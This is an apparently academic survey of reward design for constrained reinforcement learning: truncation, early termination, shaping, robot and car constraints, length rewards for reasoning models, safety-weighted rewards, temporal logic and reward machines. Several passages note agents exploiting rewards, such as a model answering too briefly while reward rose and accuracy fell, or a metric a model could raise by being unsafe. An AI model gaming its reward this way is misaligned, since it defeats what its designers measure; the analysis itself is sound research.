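Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action, which always satisfies φ and earns 0.3, and a risky one, which satisfies φ with probability 0.5 and then earns 0.9. Their expected truncated rewards are:

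| Constant c | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.95 |

The risky action is optimal until c exceeds 0.3. Truncating r and truncating r + 1 lead to different choices here, although a designer who only wants the reward to rank outcomes may regard the two as interchangeable.

The constant needed depends on the alternatives. If the risky action satisfied φ with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, its truncated value would be 0.99 · (0.9 + c), and the safe action would have the higher value only for c above 59.1. This threshold grows without limit as the risky action's probability of violating φ approaches 0, so no single constant is large enough for every problem.

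### How often the best policy may violate the formula

Truncation makes the agent trade off the probability of satisfying φ against the reward for doing so. With c = 0, an action that earns 0.9 when it satisfies φ has a higher expected reward than the safe action if it satisfies φ more than a third of the time.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can still put a lower bound on the probability that the best policy satisfies φ, because the expected value of r↓φ is at most the probability of φ. That probability is at least the best policy's truncated value, which is at least the truncated value of any other policy. The safe action earns 0.3, so the best policy satisfies φ with probability at least 0.3, whatever other actions are available. This bound is weak but nearly exact, because an action that satisfied φ with probability 0.31 and earned 1 whenever it did would be better than the safe one.

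A larger c improves the bound. If we divide r + c by 1 + c to keep it between 0 and 1, the best policy satisfies φ with probability at least (0.3 + c)/(1 + c). The bound is 0.65 for c = 1 and 0.93 for c = 9, and it reaches 0.99 only at c = 69. With c = 69, every satisfying outcome has a reward between 69 and 70 before the division, so the base reward barely distinguishes one from another.

To rule out violations, we have to maximise r only over policies that meet a constraint, such as satisfying φ with probability 1. This excludes the risky action, however large its reward.

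### Rewards paid at every step

A warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for each box it delivers. The permitted route takes five steps per delivery. A shorter route takes three, one of them across a forbidden square. In 30 steps the robot can deliver six boxes by the permitted route or ten by the shorter one.

Truncating the reward to "the robot is not on the forbidden square" changes nothing, because the robot gets no reward on that square anyway. A robot that crosses it still gets all ten rewards at the target, where the formula holds. If the run ends when the robot enters the square, the shorter route earns 0 and the permitted one earns 6. Ending the run in effect truncates each reward to "no violation so far", a formula about the history instead of the current state.

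In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) analyse this approach for deterministic processes with a fixed number of steps. When the agent exceeds its allowance of violations, it moves to a state it can't leave and receives a fixed termination reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem.

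A low termination reward works like a large c. Suppose a policy satisfies φ with probability p, earns m on average when it does, and receives −c when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

p·m − (1 − p)·c = p·(m + c) − c,

which ranks policies in the same order as (r + c)↓φ. The sign problem also returns. If each step costs 1 and ending the run costs nothing, a robot six steps from its target does best to violate the formula immediately.

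Early termination also limits what the agent experiences. Sun and colleagues compared random movement in a maze with and without lava that ended the run. With the lava, the agent rarely got far from its starting point, so it had less chance to learn about the rest of the maze. To help the policy cope with unfamiliar states, they added a recurrent network that summarises recent experience.

### Potential-based shaping

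Potential-based shaping also modifies a reward, but it provably leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a run, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(start state) remains. If every final state has potential 0, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(start state).

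Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that additions of this form don't change the best policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and its converse. The converse is that only additions of this form, apart from rescaling the reward, preserve the best policies if we assume nothing about the transitions or the base reward. Truncation adds −r in every violating state, which generally doesn't have this form, so it can change which policy is best. We need that change when the best policy for r violates the specification.

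A formula can serve as a potential too. With Φ = [φ], the agent receives γ for entering the states that satisfy φ and loses 1 for leaving them. It can't gain by entering and leaving repeatedly, because the sum over the run still reduces to the first and last potentials. These extra rewards may help it learn faster, but they can't make it respect φ if violating φ brings more reward.

Shaping is guaranteed to keep the same best policy only if the potential is 0 in final states, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the potential there is c·[φ] and we don't discount, shaping adds c·[φ] to the return, apart from a constant. This is the same bonus we got by adding c before truncating.

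*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives a reason to keep such potentials. If only reaching the goal is rewarded and all final potentials are 0, every finite run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The paper's method therefore allows non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

### Terminations in robots and cars

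Ending the run at every violation was too strict for legged robots. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried it in *CaT* on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, and the robot learned nothing. An untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never got any reward.

Their method, constraints as terminations, instead ends the stream of rewards with a probability δ that depends on how severe the violation is. In practice, it multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, while the robot keeps moving. For each constraint, the designer sets a maximum termination probability. The method multiplies this maximum by the size of the violation relative to the largest recent ones, and δ is the highest result over all constraints. Hard constraints, such as avoiding collisions, have a maximum of 1. For soft constraints, the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during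 training.

With a maximum of 0.25, one step at the largest recent violation reduces the robot's future reward by a quarter. Ten such steps leave about 6% of it. A violation one tenth as large reduces future reward by only 2.5%, so a learner will commit one if doing so raises the remaining reward by more than about 2.6%.

Only the most severe violation counts at each step. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* presents this as an advantage because designers can add constraints without retuning the others. But Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that violating several constraints at once is therefore penalised no more than violating only the worst one.

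In the 2024 simulations, the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a method based on penalties, and earned more reward. On real obstacles, however, it often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues turned the walking task into a constraint, success rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded its torque limits on those stairs 1.8% of the time, up from 0.3%.

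Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues compared a robot trained with all constraints with one trained with only the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of time each robot spent in violation.

| Soft constraint | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joints close to their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The robot trained with all constraints violated no hard constraint in 5,000 simulated runs. It often broke the soft constraint on speed, a limit of 0.25 metres per second, because distant targets were hard to reach in time without doing so. A run lasted ten seconds and targets could be up to 2.5 metres away, so the farthest ones required moving at the limit from start to finish. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues call soft constraints "strong behavioural preferences" and expect some violations to remain after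 training.

The method gives the robot no warning before it crosses a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) lets δ rise from 70% of the limit onwards and sets separate limits for the upper and lower body. The rate at which commands to a humanoid's upper-body joints changed fell from 1.63 with the original method to 0.65 with the new one. A version without the warning already achieved 0.83, so most of the improvement came from other changes. In the lower body, the original method did worse than ordinary smoothness rewards, with a rate of 6.70 compared with 5.92.

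Panchal and colleagues also keep several negative terms in the reward, such as a penalty for sliding feet. In this setup, terminations discourage violations only while the expected sum of the robot's future rewards is positive.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) combines multiplication and termination to train a simulated car. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it completes in that step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for minor infractions such as speeding. Major infractions end the run, and a collision or running a red light also subtracts one point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes after 90% of it can earn up to 89, more than the 80 earned by a car that covers 80% without an infraction. *CaRL* keeps the penalty small because an untrained car crashes often and, with a larger penalty, could learn not to start. For the same reason,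 factors for infractions that the car can't avoid early in training must stay above 0.

They compared this reward with an older one that adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. The older reward gave the car points for standing still at red lights, so the car sometimes waited through a green light for the next red one. With small training batches, the older reward led to a better driving score, 34 against 21. With batches four times as large, its score dropped to 2, while the new reward's score rose to 38. Much longer training raised the new reward's score to 64. The driving score multiplies route completion by penalty factors, which favours a reward of the same form.

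### Length limits for language models

Language models that reason before answering can use thousands of tokens, the units of text they process, on simple questions. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare several rewards for shortening models' answers to maths problems. The base reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format.

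The simplest scheme cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit and gives it −0.5, the same reward as a wrong answer. An exact truncation would give it 0, so a model unsure of the solution could gain by writing too much. For answers in a valid format, the scheme is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the reward, truncating the result to the length limit and subtracting 0.5.

Under the limit, a long correct answer still earns no more than a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a scheme called LASER, in which a correct answer earns 1 at any length and another 0.5 if it stays within a target length, while a wrong answer earns −0.5. This adds a truncated constant to the reward instead of truncating the reward. If a short attempt is correct with probability p and a long one with probability q, their expected rewards are 2p − 0.5 and 1.5q − 0.5. The long attempt is therefore better if q is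 more than a third higher than p, whereas it is never better under a hard limit.

The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average covers four sets of maths problems. The hardest set is AIME, which comes from a competition.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| Hard limit of 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
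| Hard limit of 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 19.2% | 1,646 |
| Bonus up to 8,192 tokens | 60.2% | 31.5% | 4,509 |
| Bonus with adaptive target | 60.3% | 34.2% | 3,520 |

The hard limits saved the most tokens but hurt accuracy on AIME, where over 75% of the original model's answers were longer than 8,192 tokens. The adaptive scheme sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and updates them during training. Part of its gain over the original model may come from more training on maths problems, so the comparison with the hard limits is more informative. In a 32-billion-parameter model, a variant of the adaptive scheme cut the average answer length by 38% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

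Rewarding answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts led the model to answer easy questions too briefly. Early in training, its total reward rose while its accuracy fell.

### Format and safety gates

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, train models on maths problems without checking the answers. A response in the right format earns 1 plus a length reward, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest at half the maximum length. A response in the wrong format earns the smaller of 0 and its length reward, so it never earns more than a correctly formatted one. Taking the minimum keeps negative length rewards, which multiplying by the format indicator would have raised to 0.

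With this reward for format and length, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when it was trained on correct answers. More than half of that 3.8-point difference comes from AIME, where the two trained models were only two questions apart. Rewarding format alone gave 51.6%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first 15 training steps. The format and length reward worked less well on a Llama model, which reached 35.7% with it and 38.7% with correct answers. In this setup, the right format is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

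To train GPT-5, OpenAI used a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A response with a serious violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. If s were always 0 or 1, this would be a truncated reward. But minor violations get intermediate scores, so a very helpful response with s = 0.5 can earn more than a fully safe one with h = 0.4.

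Because a dangerous answer gets a reward of zero, a bare refusal with h close to 0 would get about the same reward. Yuan and colleagues therefore also give a high helpfulness score to refusals that include an explanation and safe alternatives. In the earlier example, suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9 and an even chance of being safe, while a refusal has h = 0.3. The detailed answer then has the higher expected reward, 0.45. If a better refusal has h = 0.5, refusing has the higher expected reward.

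Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training a model either to comply or to refuse, using otherwise identical setups and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new approach made responses safer when a request could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same, the remaining violations were less severe, and helpfulness increased. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product h·s, because the example answers used in an earlier training stage also changed. Helpfulness was also averaged over safe responses only, so a model could raise its score by being unsafe whenever it would otherwise have been unhelpful. They report the share of safe responses separately, so a reader can check for this.

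## Formulas about finite histories

So far, one state was enough to decide whether a formula holds, but many requirements depend on the order of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and has not yet received it. Suppose each state records only whether the current step contains a request, a delivery of coffee, or neither. The histories "request, coffee" and "nothing, coffee" then end in the same state, but only the first deserves a reward. No function of the current state can tell them apart, so the indicator of this requirement has to be a function of the history. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian.

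### Temporal logic on finite histories

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a common language for such requirements. A trace is a finite sequence of states, and a formula is true or false at each position in it:

- A formula about states holds at a position if the state there satisfies it.
- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next position and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from now until just before then.

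"And" and "not" work as before. "Eventually φ" abbreviates true U φ, and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually ¬φ". A history satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the history's first position.

Because the history ends, "not next φ" differs from "next not φ". At the last position X φ and X ¬φ are both false, since nothing comes next. We can therefore define a formula "last" as ¬X true, which holds only at the last position. The coffee requirement becomes

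φ = eventually (request ∧ X (¬coffee U (coffee ∧ last))).

The history contains a request, and the first coffee delivery after that request happens in the last step. For simplicity, assume that a request and a delivery never happen in the same step.

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, also propose a more expressive logic, LDLf, which describes histories by patterns with sequence, choice and repetition. The coffee pattern is "anything, then a request, then any number of steps without coffee, then coffee". Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a physician who should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), and who should upload the records (c) occasionally and always at the end. In LDLf the pattern is ((a; b)\*; c)\*, where the star means repetition. Expressing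 it in LTLf takes five separate conditions, and some LDLf patterns cannot be expressed in LTLf.

### Pairs of formulas and rewards

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, specified rewards by assigning values to temporal formulas. Brafman and colleagues do this with pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). After every step, the agent earns rᵢ for each formula φᵢ that the history so far satisfies. For a history h, the reward is

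R(h) = Σ rᵢ · [φᵢ](h).

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues write the reward with the indicator in this way. Each term is a constant truncated to a formula, but the formula is now about a history. With the pairs (φ, 1) and (eventually (coffee ∧ last) ∧ ¬φ, −0.2), the robot earns 1 for a requested coffee and loses 0.2 for an unrequested one.

### From the formula to a state

Most methods for solving an MDP require a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The remedy is to add to the state whatever information about the past is needed to evaluate the formula. For the coffee robot, this takes three steps.

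First, we translate the formula into a finite automaton, a device that reads the history one state at a time. It has finitely many states of its own, one of them the start state, and some of them are accepting. It ends in an accepting state exactly when the history satisfies the formula. The coffee automaton starts in "idle", and its only accepting state is "served":

| Automaton state | On request | On coffee | On neither |
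|---|---|---|---|
| idle | waiting | idle | idle |
| waiting | waiting | served | waiting |
| served | waiting | idle | idle |

Each of the three states corresponds to a condition on the rest of the history. In "idle", the rest must satisfy φ. In "waiting", it must either satisfy φ or contain its first coffee at the very end. In "served", the history may end immediately, but if it continues, the rest must satisfy φ. Algorithms can build the automaton by computing these conditions step by step, and two histories that leave the same condition can share a state.

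Second, we form the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Because the automaton is deterministic, an action leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability as from s to s′ in the original MDP, where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q after reading s′.

Third, the reward is the indicator of the accepting states, so the agent receives 1 when q′ is "served" and 0 otherwise. Brafman and colleagues prove that corresponding histories have the same transition probabilities and rewards in both models, so an optimal policy for the product gives an optimal policy for the original problem. When a robot is in the kitchen with a full cup, its one MDP state corresponds to several product states, so it can deliver the cup in "waiting" and stay put in "idle".

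In the product, φ is the state formula "q is accepting". The indicator [φ] and the truncation r↓φ are functions of the current state, and all their laws still apply. If the base reward r is 1 for hot coffee and 0.5 for lukewarm coffee, r↓φ is 0.5 for a lukewarm cup that someone requested and 0 for a hot cup that nobody requested. For a conjunction of two history formulas, we run both automata and multiply their indicators. The ghost variable "seen", which let us reward only the first visit to a state, was a two-state automaton of this kind.

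For state formulas, an opponent with memory can't lower the guaranteed probability below what a memoryless one achieves. For formulas about finite histories, this result holds only in the product. Suppose an opponent picks heads or tails, after which the game either ends, with probability 1/2, or returns to the same state for another pick. The formula requires all picks to agree. A memoryless opponent always makes the same pick, so the formula always holds. An opponent who remembers the first pick can pick the other side the second time, which lowers the probability to 1/2. In the product, the automaton state records the first pick, so a memoryless opponent can also achieve 1/2.

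### When to pay

Brafman and colleagues pay at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. We could also pay only the first time, or pay 1 when the automaton enters the accepting states and take 1 back when it leaves them. Here are the three schemes on a run of six steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | request | – | coffee | coffee | request | coffee | |
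| Automaton state | waiting | waiting | served | idle | waiting | served | |
| Every accepting step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First acceptance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 entering, −1 leaving | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the robot gets a reward of 1 at every accepting step, its total reward is the number of coffees it delivers on request, which is probably what its owner wants. If it is rewarded only at the first accepting step, it has no reason to serve anyone after the first customer. Under the third scheme, the total so far is 1 if the history satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. If the run stopped after step 5, this total would be 0, while the total under each of the other two schemes would be 1.

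The reward in the third scheme is [q′ accepting] − [q accepting] at each step. All intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

[last automaton state accepting] − [start state accepting].

If the start state is not accepting, the undiscounted sum of rewards is the indicator of the whole finite run: 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) prove this for the specification language SPECTRL in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*. Every SPECTRL formula requires the agent to achieve something, so its automaton never starts in an accepting state. In their version, the agent receives the reward for a state only when it leaves that state, so a run needs one extra step at the end. For "always not o", the start state is accepting, and the sum is 0 if the run satisfies the formula and −1 if it doesn't. Adding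 a reward of 1 at the start turns this sum into the indicator.

Jothimurugan and colleagues use the scheme for several agents with separate specifications, such as cars at a crossing. To check whether one car could gain by breaking an agreed plan, they let that car maximise its satisfaction probability while the others try to minimise it. The learning algorithm for this game needs rewards at every step. The scheme's rewards sum to the indicator on every run, so their expected sum is the satisfaction probability whatever policies the cars follow.

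With discounting, the terms no longer cancel. If γ = 0.9, a robot that enters an accepting state at step 3 and leaves it at step 4 keeps a reward of 0.9³ − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.07, even if the run ends in violation. It could collect more by entering and leaving again. Potential-based shaping with the potential [φ] avoids this, because its discounted sum over T steps is γ^T · [φ] if the start state isn't accepting.

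The schemes also differ for formulas that, once true, stay true. For "eventually g", the second and third schemes each give a total reward of 1, but the first gives the reward again at every step after g. The same repetition is useful in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues express its usual reward as the pair (¬eventually goal, −1), which gives a reward of −1 at every step until the car reaches the top.

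A designer can instead write into the formula when the reward is given. Brafman and colleagues list formulas that reward a goal only the first time, or at most once every k steps. In an example from Camacho and colleagues, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Their formula also requires that, after getting the coffee, the robot be in the office only at the last position in the history. Any longer history with a second step in the office violates the formula, so the robot can't earn the reward twice.

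To reward only complete runs, Brafman and colleagues add an action "stop", which makes a new proposition "done" true and ends the run, and they replace each φᵢ with done ∧ φᵢ. This changes what the agent should do when there are several formulas. For example, with one reward for "the robot is in the kitchen now" and another for "the robot is in the office now", a robot rewarded at every step can collect both by walking from one room to the other, but a robot rewarded only at the end can collect just one. All rewards are now in final states, as Pardo and colleagues assume, but the run also needs a step limit, since the robot might never choose "stop". Without a limit, the formulas have to be about infinite runs, which require other automata.

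### Reward machines

The automaton with its rewards is a simple case of a reward machine, a finite automaton that emits a reward function at each step. In the definition by Camacho and colleagues, the machine reads labels such as "request" or "coffee", changes its state and selects a function that computes the step's reward from the current MDP state, the action and the next MDP state. A machine that selects the base reward r on every move into an accepting state and the constant 0 on every other move computes r↓φ for a history formula φ.

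Camacho and colleagues translate each pair (φᵢ, rᵢ) into an automaton that emits rᵢ on acceptance, then run the automata side by side and add up their rewards. They prove that the resulting machine gives exactly the rewards that the pairs specify. The method also works for other languages, such as regular expressions, whose formulas can be translated into finite automata.

A machine that emits plain numbers can also be translated back into pairs of formulas and rewards. For each machine state q, De Giacomo and colleagues take an LDLf formula that holds for exactly the histories that lead to q and pair it with the reward for q. Pairs and such machines can thus express the same rewards, though a machine is sometimes easier to write, while a formula can be much shorter.

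A learner that has the machine's transition rules can use a single step to learn about several machine states. When the robot delivers an unrequested cup, the learner can compute that the same action would have earned 1 in the state "waiting", and learn from that too. The algorithm QRM does this for all machine states after every step. In the experiments by Camacho and colleagues, QRM learned far faster than ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the state the agent was in.

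### The cost in states

If the MDP has 1,000 states, its product with the coffee automaton has up to 3,000. With several formulas, the sizes of their automata multiply, so five three-state automata can raise the number to 243,000.

Putting rewards on moves instead of states can reduce the number of states needed. The coffee states "idle" and "served" respond identically to every future event and differ only in that the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching "served". If we attach that reward to the move itself, we can merge them and keep two states, one with an open request and one without.

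Brafman and colleagues prove that the product of the smallest automata for the individual formulas can't be made smaller if we need to know which formulas hold. De Giacomo and colleagues give up this information and keep only the total reward. Suppose there are n formulas, each with reward 1, and the i-th requires that only pᵢ is true at step i. After n steps, the separate automata have to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations of true and false formulas, while a merged machine only has to track how many are true. De Giacomo and colleagues say that merging makes the machine smaller by a factorial factor in such an example, but their count includes combinations of automaton states that no history can reach.

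The automaton for a single formula can also be enormous, in the worst case doubly exponential in the formula's length. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided, using a task in which an agent performs sequences of n actions and then, on command, has to repeat one of them. The formula's length grows only with n², but the automaton has to track which sequences have been performed so far. With two actions and n = 5 there are 32 possible sequences, so it has to distinguish 2³² sets of them, about 4.3 billion. According to Brafman and colleagues, the automata are manageable in most practical cases.

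Restricting the language limits the number of machine states, which is at most singly exponential for SPECTRL formulas. Another option is to write formulas about the past, such as "coffee now, and no coffee since an earlier request". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that computing the automaton then takes exponentially less computation. The past version of LTLf can express the same properties as LTLf, but translating an existing formula into it takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write formulas about the past from the start.

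### Restraining bolts: adding instead of multiplying

In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that limits what a droid can do. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use the name for a set of history formulas that an outside authority attaches to a learning agent. The agent has its own base reward r, and the bolt adds its payments:

r + Σ rᵢ · [qᵢ accepting].

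In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors.

Suppose each delivery is worth 1 and the bolt adds a bonus B at the end of the evening if the robot has followed the rules. A policy that ignores the rules makes ten deliveries, and one that follows them makes six. With the bolt, the two policies get 10 and 6 + B, so the robot follows the rules only if B is more than 4. Truncating the evening's delivery total to the formula φ would give 0 and 6, with no bonus to choose. With the bolt, the expected total is E(r) + B · Pr(φ), where r is the evening's delivery total. This equals the expected total under a penalty of B for a violation, plus the constant B.

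Addition has an advantage over truncation when the base reward is negative. A robot that enters a forbidden zone still incurs its step penalties, which it would escape under truncation, and it also loses the bonus. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the authority needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards to scale its own rewards, but they leave the choice of scale open.

The agent and the bolt may observe different features of the world. The party robot can't recognise guests or remember who received what, while the bolt has access to the guests' identities and ages. The robot receives only the current automaton states from the bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues state that an optimal policy needs just these states and the robot's own observations, but their proof assumes that, given both, the hidden features have no further influence on what happens next. In their version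 of the video game Breakout, the agent observes the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, and where the ball bounces depends on which bricks are left, so a policy that also observed the bricks might do better.

The agents nevertheless learned to clear the Breakout columns from left to right, as the bolt required. Training took between five minutes and an hour, depending on whether the agent could also shoot at the bricks. De Giacomo and colleagues had chosen the time limits so that training always found a policy that met the specification. The results therefore show that agents can learn such policies, but not how reliably they would do so in a fixed training time.

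### Formulas inside the atoms

All these constructions need a rule for when an atom such as "coffee" is true. Usually a programmer writes this rule as a labelling function, which maps each state to a list of the atoms true in it. The formula is evaluated only on these lists, so an error in the labelling function changes the task even if the formula is correct.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, open the box by allowing first-order formulas as atoms. For a warehouse robot at position (x, y), the atom "at the right object" can be

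(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10,

where (xₒ, yₒ) is the object's position, r is here a distance and i is the object's identifier. An SMT solver, a general program for checking formulas about numbers and other kinds of data, determines whether the atom is true in the current state. To define a new task, the designer writes a new formula and, if necessary, supplies values for its constants.

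The rest of the construction stays the same. One of their tasks requires a car to reach point A and then point B while keeping x within certain limits. Olivieri and colleagues replace the condition on x with the letter α₁, "near A" with α₂ and "near B" with α₃. The result is the ordinary LTLf formula

always α₁ ∧ eventually (α₂ ∧ eventually α₃),

which they translate into an automaton and combine with the MDP. At each step, the solver determines which letters are true, and the automaton moves accordingly.

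The formulas leave out the full logic's operator for referring to a variable's value at the next step. With that operator, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether any history satisfies it. Without it, the question is decidable if the underlying theory is decidable, as arithmetic on the real numbers is. Leaving out the operator means that an atom cannot directly state that the car's speed changes by at most 1 between two steps, but a designer can express this by storing the previous speed in the state.

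Olivieri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car park and a simulated robot arm. A standard learning algorithm on the product MDP performed poorly on most tasks and never found a successful policy for the more complex parking tasks. On the hardest one, only a version that added two kinds of artificial experience to the training data succeeded. The solver makes the reward easier to specify, but the car still receives no reward until it has completed the whole task.

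## Infinite runs and the failure of discounted rewards

A robot that must never hit an obstacle, or must keep returning to its charger, may run forever. The expected value of its formula's indicator function is still the probability that the run satisfies the formula, but an infinite run has no last step at which to give the indicator as a reward.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, uses the operators of LTLf on infinite runs. The table shows what a finite history can settle.

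| Formula | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| φ now and at the next step | yes | yes |
| eventually g | yes | no |
| always φ | no | yes |
| infinitely often φ ("always eventually φ") | no | no |

Cutting off the run doesn't help with the last formula, because on a finite history "always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ" both mean only that φ holds at the last position.

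The usual replacement is a reward at every step. We then combine the rewards r₁, r₂, … into a discounted sum or a long-run average, which is the limit of

(1/t) · E(r₁ + … + r_t)

as t grows. (If there is no limit, the definition takes the lower limit.) The hope is that the policy with the highest sum or average also has the highest satisfaction probability.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an optimality-preserving translation as a computable function that takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and formula, and returns a reward. For all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises this reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. The translation can't use the transition probabilities because a learner doesn't know them. It may rank suboptimal policies in any order.

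### No discount factor works everywhere

Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation exists from "eventually g" to discounted rewards. In an earlier example, discounting reversed the ranking of two policies, and a larger γ corrected the ranking. The theorem implies that no γ is large enough for every environment.

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky action and a slow one. The risky action reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.6 and otherwise never reaches it. The slow action leads to a waiting room, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability q at each step. If q is positive, the slow action reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the right choice.

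Let the agent receive 1 at its first visit to the goal, discounted by γ per step. Both actions take one step, so we can start discounting after it. The risky action is then worth 0.6, and the slow one is worth γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)):

| Discount factor | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

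Wherever the entry is below 0.6, a learner takes the risky action and needlessly fails 40% of the time. For each q (column), some γ would correct this, but the designer has to choose γ before anyone knows q, and each γ (row) fails for some q. At q = 1 − γ, for example, the slow action is worth γ/(1 + γ), which is less than 1/2 for every γ below 1.

A more elaborate reward doesn't help. The proof by Alur and colleagues uses a similar environment and allows any reward between 0 and 1 per step, even one that depends on the whole history:

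1. Suppose first that the waiting room never opens and the risky action always succeeds. Only the risky action is right, so its discounted reward must be higher by some gap ε.
2. All rewards after step t add up to at most γ^t/(1 − γ). We can make this less than ε/2 by choosing a large t.
3. Now let the waiting room open with a probability so small that the agent is nearly certain to spend the first t steps there. The rewards for those steps are the same as before, and later ones hardly count, so the risky action still has the higher value.
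4. It keeps the higher value if we lower its success probability slightly below 1. But then only the slow action maximises the probability of reaching the goal.

The proof for "always φ" is similar.

Some methods, including one that Alur and colleagues discuss, change the environment as well as the reward. To handle "infinitely often φ", their example sends the agent to an extra final state with probability 1 − λ after each visit to an accepting state of the automaton. The agent then maximises its probability of reaching this final state. A run with infinitely many visits reaches it with probability 1, and a run with N visits reaches it with probability 1 − λ^N. With λ = 0.99, a policy that makes 100 visits and then stops reaches the final state with probability 0.63, although it violates the formula. A large enough λ always exists, but how large again depends on the transition probabilities.

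Discounted training is still common. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) combine an automaton-based reward with a discounted return and state that the resulting policy is guaranteed to maximise the satisfaction probability. This guarantee can't hold in every environment if γ is fixed, although their method outperformed older ones in the environments they tested.

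### Long-run averages and the petrol station

The long-run average reward doesn't have this problem with "eventually g". Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has reached g. The average is 1 for a run that reaches g, however late, and 0 for any other run, so its expected value equals the satisfaction probability. In the example, the slow action gets 1 and the risky one 0.6 for every positive q. For "always φ", the machine gives 1 at every step until the first violation.

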